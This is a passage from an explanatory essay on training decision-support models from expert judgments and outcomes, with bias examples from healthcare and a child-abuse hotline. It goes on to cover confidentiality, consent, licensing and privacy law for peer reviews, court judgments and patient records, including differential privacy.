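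This study avoided selective labels because the data came from a research project that recorded participants' pain whether or not a doctor had decided to treat it. Leskovec concludes that "the pain is in the knee", though more than half of the racial gap remained unexplained. He also expects that the model would help more Black and low-income patients qualify for knee replacements. The study didn't test whether those patients would benefit from surgery, which doctors can observe only in patients who have had the operation.

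### Health costs as a biased label

An outcome can also be a worse guide than an expert. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them additional help. The algorithm affected millions of people, and at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

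The algorithm was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care costs $12,000 a year and the other's costs $8,000 because that patient has trouble getting appointments. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient as much more in need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

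Ordinary tests of accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem, because the algorithm could predict costs well and still misjudge illness. In the knee study, by contrast, patients reported their pain directly. A medical bill exists only if a patient reached a clinic and somebody there decided to provide treatment, so costs partly record earlier verdicts. Citations have a similar weakness, since acceptance by a leading conference brings a paper more readers who might cite it.

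### Learning from experts where they agree

If outcomes are missing for some cases and misleading for others, a developer could use both kinds of label. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from experts where they consistently make the same decision and from outcomes everywhere else. The training label is

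$$Y^{A} = \begin{cases} D & \text{if experts are consistent about such cases} \\ Y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $D$ is the expert's decision and $Y$ is the outcome.

Each case has only one expert's decision, so the researchers have to infer whether other experts would agree. They train a model to predict the decision and select the cases where it is at least 95 percent sure. If the model is well calibrated, experts made the predicted decision in at least 95 percent of those cases. But one expert may have handled nearly all the cases of a certain kind, so the researchers also measure each expert's influence on the prediction, as in their method for choosing a second doctor, and exclude cases where it depends too heavily on a few people.

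Weighting can't help when doctors never order a test for a certain kind of patient, because there are no test results to weight. The doctors' consistent decision not to test can still be used as a label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues first tried the method in simulations based on the vital signs of real emergency patients. They simulated 20 experts who decided which patients needed priority. The outcome label was whether the patient was later hospitalised, so it missed some old patients and patients in severe pain who also needed priority. Each figure in the table is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who needs priority above one who doesn't.

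| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess on some cases, very accurate on the rest | 79.6% | 54.4% | 85.8% |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 79.5% | 66.9% | 81.6% |
| All turn away 80% of women who need priority | 79.5% | 61.2% | 80.7% |
| All turn away every woman | 79.5% | 54.4% | 60.2% |

In the first row, the combined model outperformed the other two. The researchers had designed these experts to be accurate wherever they agreed, so the result shows what the method can do when its main assumption is true.

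The second and third rows involve severe discrimination, but it had little effect on the combined model. Women's chances still varied enough that the model of the experts gave less than a 95 percent probability that they would be turned away, so the method used outcomes for them. In the last row, all the experts discriminated. The method treated their agreement as expertise, and the combined model did far worse than one trained on outcomes alone.

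### Calls to a child-abuse hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested the method on 46,544 calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The county's existing algorithm predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, but a child can be at risk without needing to be removed.

A model trained on removals predicted them well, but it was much worse than a model of the call workers at finding cases where the social worker later confirmed the allegations or the county offered the family services. The combined model predicted removals about as well as the model trained on removals, and found considerably more of these other cases among its highest-ranked calls. It wasn't trained on confirmed allegations or offers of services.

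This is the best evidence that the compromise works outside a simulation, but both additional outcomes are also decisions by professionals. The test therefore partly measures whether call workers and social workers have similar ideas of risk. If they shared a prejudice against certain families, learning from the call workers could improve the model's results on this test. A Black child was involved in 50.0 percent of the combined model's top quarter of calls, compared with 48.8 percent for the model trained on removals and 51.9 percent for the model of the call workers, so combining the labels made little difference to this share. The evaluation also covered only calls that workers had chosen to investigate, because the other calls had no outcomes.

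In the 2018 version of the study, adding expert labels barely changed performance on the real hotline data. There were few labels to add because workers consistently rejected only a small number of calls. The method helps most when experts make the same decision about many cases and have good reasons for it.

### When agreement is not evidence

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest looking for a bias that all the experts share by checking how much the combined labels change the selection rates of different groups. In the simulation where every expert turned away all women, the gap between women and men moved by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the less extreme cases. Such a large shift is a warning sign of shared bias, but a smaller one could reflect either a bias or a justified correction. For example, removing the bias in the health-cost algorithm would also change how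 many Black patients it selects.

Judges may also decide consistently because a rule requires it. The 2018 paper suggests that defendants who are ineligible for bail could be among the cases where a model learns from the judges. But if the law requires every judge to jail these defendants, the judges' agreement is not evidence of whether the defendants would return to court. A developer who labelled them all as likely to miss court would be teaching the model to treat a legal requirement as a fact about their behaviour.

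In other cases, neither the decision nor the outcome can reveal the mistake. Suppose doctors wrongly believe that patients with a certain brain injury can't recover, and so withdraw life support. The patients die, which appears to confirm the prognosis. The doctors' decisions and the outcomes agree, so a model trained on either will learn that recovery is impossible.

To find such errors, someone has to decide some cases differently and record what happens. A journal could do this easily by publishing a few randomly chosen papers that its editors would normally reject. But a court can't release defendants the law requires it to jail, and a hospital would need strong ethical grounds to vary the care of patients its doctors believe they already understand.

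## Confidentiality, consent and the law

Most people in these records were asking for a decision or giving one, and few knew that a developer might later train a model on the records. Whether a developer may do so depends on what the institution promised these people and on the law where it operates.

The case for using such records is strongest when the public funds the institution. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, urges the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of biomedical research, to publish the scores of every grant application, funded or not. Outsiders could then check whether the agency supports a wide range of ideas or favours narrow theories. Records have exposed gatekeepers' mistakes before. Researchers needed court files to show that New York judges released many of the riskiest defendants. The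 French deputy Houlié (2026), in *Amendement N° 6*, calls judicial data a common good to which citizens and lawyers should have equal access.

The first objection to training on these records is that people gave the information in confidence. A reviewer may have criticised a powerful colleague only because the colleague would never learn who wrote the review. A rejected grant application may contain an idea that a rival could use. A patient describes symptoms in order to get treatment, and often cannot realistically refuse to have a file. Losing confidentiality could also make the records less useful, because reviewers and doctors who expect strangers to read their notes may leave out the frank objections that make the notes worth learning from.

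### Grant applications and manuscripts

At least three reviewers write critiques of each NIH application. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), the applicant, the applicant's institution, NIH program staff and members of an advisory council have access to the critiques and scores.

Since June 2023, NIH has prohibited reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Under NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), a reviewer also breaches confidentiality by uploading content or original concepts from an application or a critique to an online AI tool. NIH reasons that nobody can guarantee where such a tool sends the data or who will use it later. Reviewers must sign an agreement to follow the rule. NIH may make exceptions for accessibility technology.

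The notice binds reviewers and members of advisory bodies. It doesn't cover whether NIH could train a model on its own files, which wouldn't raise the concern about outside servers.

Those files may soon contain less information. NIH asked for comments until October 2026 on changing how it reports reviews. According to Marcum, broad categories would replace the numerical scores, with "Competitive" covering the 26th to the 50th percentile. An application that narrowly missed funding would get the same label as one that needed a complete redesign. Even if NIH published every score, the weaker half of applications would generally have no final score, because panels give final scores only to the applications they discuss.

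Journals make similar promises to authors. In 2023, Elsevier and Springer Nature, two of the largest publishers, told reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools. These rules prevent reviewers from disclosing an author's work, but they don't settle whether a publisher may train a model on its own archive of reviews. That depends on the terms authors and reviewers accepted when they used the journal's system, and older agreements are unlikely to mention AI.

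### What a licence covers

Posting a review on a public website doesn't automatically give others permission to use it. Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022) found in *Yes-Yes-Yes* that neither ICLR nor NeurIPS then said whether authors and reviewers had consented to the reuse of their data. PeerRead and three other collections of reviews had no clear licence. ICLR's reviews now have a clear licence, but researchers who use older collections may still have no written permission.

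A developer with a copyright licence for a review could still lack a legal basis for processing it under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR requires anyone who processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, to have a legal basis such as consent. Dycke and colleagues argue that anonymous reviews are personal data because the editors know who wrote them and the writing itself may reveal the author.

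Anonymity makes reviews harder to license. Most Creative Commons licences, the standard licences for sharing work openly, require users to credit the author, which they can't do if the author's name must stay secret. Putting the reviews in the public domain would avoid this problem but give up all control over how others use them.

### Donated reviews at ACL Rolling Review

Dycke and colleagues designed a consent scheme for ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). A review becomes public only after three people or groups say yes:

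1. The reviewer agrees to donate all their reviews from that round, and may ask for credit by name.
2. The conference accepts the paper, so that the review can't reveal unpublished work.
3. The authors agree to release the paper and its reviews.

Reviewers and authors transfer a licence to the ACL, which solves the problem of crediting anonymous authors. Others may then share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source and apply the same licence to their adaptations. A company selling a reviewing model trained on this data would therefore need separate permission or a copyright exception, such as the one for text and data mining in EU law.

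The researchers followed the reviews from three rounds in late 2021:

| Stage | Reviews remaining | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 11,621 | 100% |
| Reviewer agreed | 5,656 | 49% |
| Conference accepted the paper | 1,815 | 16% |
| Authors agreed | 463 | 4% |

Of 4,138 active reviewers, 2,147 answered the request for consent, and only 6 percent of those refused. Almost all the reviewers who did not consent at this stage never replied. Authors were more reluctant, even though their papers had been successful. About 37 percent explicitly refused, and some told the organisers privately that they feared the publication of unfair negative reviews.

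Consent caused surprisingly little skew. The donated reviews had almost the same distribution of scores as the full set, and reviewers of papers with divided scores still donated. The authors' decision made the scores only slightly more positive. Most of the skew came from excluding reviews of papers the conference rejected. Weighting can't repair this because the dataset has no reviews of rejected papers to weight, just as it can't help when judges never release a certain kind of defendant.

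The scheme also leaves some papers with incomplete sets of reviews. Papers had 3.2 reviews on average, but papers in the public set had only 2.0. Suppose a paper received scores of 3, 6 and 8, and the reviewer who gave the 3 never answered the request. The public record then shows only the 6 and the 8, and a model trained on it would learn that nobody objected. If half of all reviewers donate, independently of one another, only one in eight papers with three reviewers will have a complete set. For developers who want to learn from disagreement, these gaps could be a worse problem than the small size of the collection.

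The scheme is still a good way to get clear permission, and the collection can grow with each round. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) reports that ACL Rolling Review was collecting new data every two months. Dycke and colleagues also considered a protected collection for reviews that reviewers had donated but that couldn't be made public. It would include rejected papers, but somebody would have to store it, decide who gets access and punish misuse. ACL Rolling Review had not started such a collection when they wrote.

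### The OpenReview leak

On November 27, 2025, ICLR's organisers learned of a bug in OpenReview that let outsiders retrieve the hidden names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. An hour after the fix, the organisers learned that a file on 10,000 submissions was already circulating. ICLR says the leak affected more than 10,000 papers, or 45 percent of the conference, and it received reports that people may have exploited the bug as early as November 11.

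Someone then posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR banned the person who had spread the names and, by December 1, got all the public copies it knew of taken down. It couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

The leak did much less damage at ACL Rolling Review. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the impact as very minor because reviewers had already finished nearly all their reviews.

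The reviews were already public. OpenReview had kept the reviewers anonymous by storing their names where outsiders weren't supposed to reach them. Despite years of careful practice, a single bug was enough to reveal who they were, without anyone having to analyse writing styles or guess who the experts on a topic were.

The leaked file would also be valuable for training because it contains the reviewer names that jury learning needs. A developer could match the names to the reviews and build models of particular reviewers, which authors could use to learn what each reviewer tends to accept. The ACL warns that any use of the leaked information breaks OpenReview's terms and could lead to a multi-year ban from ACL conferences, but a developer who trained a model in private would be hard to catch.

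In a second breach, in January 2026, an attacker downloaded about 500 papers submitted to CCS 2026, a computer security conference, from another reviewing platform, HotCRP. According to *Security notice 202601* (2026), the attacker couldn't get the reviews or the reviewers' identities. The breach could still harm authors with unpublished results, because it exposed their ideas.

### Public judgments and secret deliberations

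Courts publish judgments so that the parties know why they won or lost and everyone else can find out what the law is and whether courts apply it equally. Judges deliberate in private so they can test arguments, change their minds and vote without pressure from the parties. A model trained on judgments therefore learns from the reasons courts were willing to defend in public.

The Ludet working group's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), written for the French justice minister, describes how countries differ in publishing court decisions. In the United States, judgments are generally public and include the judges' names. No specific rules limit their reuse, and companies sell analyses of individual judges. Spain publishes many judgments, but in a format that makes bulk analysis difficult, and gives usable files only to certain legal publishers. In Germany,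 judges often decide which of their own decisions are worth publishing, and by some estimates 99 percent are never published. A model trained on published German judgments would therefore learn mostly from cases that judges considered important.

France publishes far more judgments than Germany but removes the parties' names. The working group notes that the judgments usually remain personal data even then, because a neighbour or a journalist may recognise the people from the facts. French law allows others to reuse the judgments as long as they neither try to identify those people nor make it possible to do so.

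### France's ban on profiling judges

French judgments normally include the judges' names. Since March 2019, it has been a crime to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional conduct. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

The ban followed a dispute about asylum cases. In 2016 the lawyer and machine-learning expert Michaël Benesty published an analysis showing that some judges rejected nearly all asylum requests while others rejected few. He also created a website where anyone could compare judges. *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Langford and Madsen, Verfassungsblog, 2019) reports that judges sent Benesty many emails and that their union published critical articles.

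Judges argued that statistics naming them would push them towards the average decision and reduce their independence. There are other reasons for the ban. A litigant who knew which judges were lenient could try to get a case in front of one of them, and an angry litigant could use a ranking to justify threats. And because French courts keep their votes secret, a judge's ranking may reflect decisions that the judge opposed but two colleagues supported.

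Langford and Madsen accept that judges need protection from harassment but think the ban is far too broad. Taken literally, it covers noncommercial research and even traditional legal scholarship that links a doctrine to a particular judge. They believe it violates freedom of expression. They also see Benesty's results as strong evidence of bias, because the cases were assigned to judges at random and a judge's personal leanings shouldn't decide who gets asylum.

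The ban allows developers to train a model on French verdicts in general, but it seems to prohibit the research that would show whether those verdicts are worth imitating. The New York bail studies, for example, depended on knowing which judge had decided each case. It is unclear whether using invented names, as Zambrano did, is enough to comply, because a researcher has to use the real names to sort the rulings by judge, and readers may still be able to identify the judges from the results.

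In 2025 the Ludet working group went further, voting almost unanimously to propose removing the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from published judgments. It cited insults and threats against judges on social media. At present, a judge has to show a particular risk to get a name removed, and by then the judgment may already be online. Under the proposal, companies and researchers who needed fuller versions could get them through an agreement with France's highest civil and criminal court, and might have to pay.

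A 2026 government bill would have removed names from judgments, but the National Assembly deleted the article after Houlié objected that it would make judgments harder to understand and might let private companies capture judicial data. LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026) reports that deputies also feared for the rights of defendants. In July a joint committee of both chambers left the article out, although one of its rapporteurs regretted this (Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire*, 2026). That left in place the 2019 compromise, which lets anyone read a judge's name but forbids using it to study how that judge decides.

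### Patients' records

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how doctors, hospitals and insurers share patient records. It doesn't restrict de-identified data, so a hospital can give such data to a developer without asking the patients. The hospital can de-identify a file in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and detailed addresses, if it knows of no way to identify the patient from the rest. Or an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. To share identifiable records for research, a hospital generally needs the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

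The first method works better for tables than for doctors' notes, which contain most of what a second opinion can teach. Suppose that software finds 99 percent of the names in a set of notes, and that each patient's file mentions 20. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one name remains in a file is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} = 0.18$$

European law is stricter about what counts as anonymous. If a hospital replaces names with codes but keeps the key, the GDPR still applies to its records. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the same records may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Health data get special protection, so a developer needs the patient's explicit consent or another exception, such as one for scientific research with suitable safeguards. The EU's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space will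 let public bodies grant access to health records for purposes that include training AI. Most of the rules on this access will apply from 2029, and patients will have a right to opt out.

Keeping records secure doesn't settle whether a project has permission to use them, as a British dispute shows. Researchers at two London universities trained a model called Foresight to predict patients' future health from their medical histories. They used de-identified records covering about 57 million people in England, and the records stayed inside a secure system run by NHS England, the body in charge of the country's health service. But NHS England had made the data from family doctors available for research on COVID-19. In 2025, representatives of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told them the data was being used to train an AI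 model, and NHS England paused the project.

The researchers presented Foresight as COVID-19 research, and a model that predicts the effects of an infection could well qualify. But a model trained on whole medical histories can also predict many other things. Permission to train a general model is much harder to confine to its original purpose than permission for a single statistical study, which limits what anyone can learn from the data.

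Asking every patient for consent would respect their wishes but could skew the data. If people from a group that distrusts hospitals refuse more often, the training data will include fewer of them and the model may perform worse, as the knee-pain model did when trained without Black patients. An opt-out usually loses fewer people than a request for active consent, as the lack of response from half the ACL reviewers suggests, but it assumes that patients who never heard of the project are willing.

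### Removing names

Developers can reduce some of these risks by removing identities before training. This protects people from a casual reader, but the remaining facts may still single someone out. Suppose a file gives a patient's sex, year of birth and a diagnosis that affects one person in 1,000. In a city of 200,000 people whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years, the expected number of matches is

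$$200{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{80} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 1.25$$

Writing style can also reveal who wrote an anonymous review. Software can compare features such as punctuation and favourite phrases with those in papers by likely reviewers. ACL Rolling Review warns donors about this risk. A review's content can identify the reviewer too, for example when the reviewer demands citations to one person's work.

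A language model could rewrite each review to disguise its style, but the developer would then be training on AI-written text, with the loss of variety that Ho and colleagues found. Rewriting human reviews might do less harm, since the ratings would stay the same, but it could still remove unusual objections. Rewriting also wouldn't hide an unpublished idea, because the review discusses that idea.

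### Training inside the institution

A hospital or publisher can instead keep its records on its own computers and run the developer's software there. Several hospitals can train a shared model by exchanging only updates to the model's internal numbers. Both arrangements prevent the developer from copying the files, but the finished model may contain some of the text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including people's names and contact details.

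The risk depends on what the model produces. A model that writes whole reviews, such as TrustReviewer, may repeat passages it has memorised. Returning only a score gives an attacker much less information, though the score may still reveal whether a particular file was in the training data.

Keeping the records and the model inside an institution also prevents outside critics from examining them. St George's used its biased admissions program for years before Collier tested it. An institution that won't release its records could at least let independent auditors query the model.

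### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. During training, the developer caps the influence of each example on every update, then adds random noise to hide what remains. Suppose that $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of training data that differ by a single record. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

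$$P(M(D) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a patient's file was in the training data. If $\delta$ is zero, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The limit is 52 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 73 percent when it is 1, and 99.97 percent when it is 8. At 8, the guarantee by itself rules out very little, although real attacks often fall well below the limit.

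The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. If that is one review, a reviewer who wrote five has a combined $\varepsilon$ five times as large. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each review, the limit for the reviewer rises from 73 to 99.3 percent. Protection for an unpublished idea weakens in the same way if three reviewers and an area chair all describe it. The developer can treat everything about one person or one paper as a single record, but must then add more noise to give the same protection.

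Differential privacy adds noise to make a few records hard to detect, which conflicts with the aim of learning from disagreement. A model can still learn what thousands of reviewers have in common, but a lone dissent or a rare illness may appear in only a few records. Accuracy therefore tends to suffer most on unusual cases, which are often the ones where a second opinion is most useful.

It also doesn't give anyone a say in whether a developer uses their data, or a way to withdraw it later. Dycke and colleagues chose a licence that donors can't revoke as long as users follow its terms, partly because withdrawals would keep changing the dataset and make research harder to repeat. Where people have a right to withdraw, deleting their files won't change a model already trained on them. The developer can retrain it without those files, which is easy when training costs as little as it did for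 Gong and colleagues but would be very expensive for a model built from the records of 57 million people.
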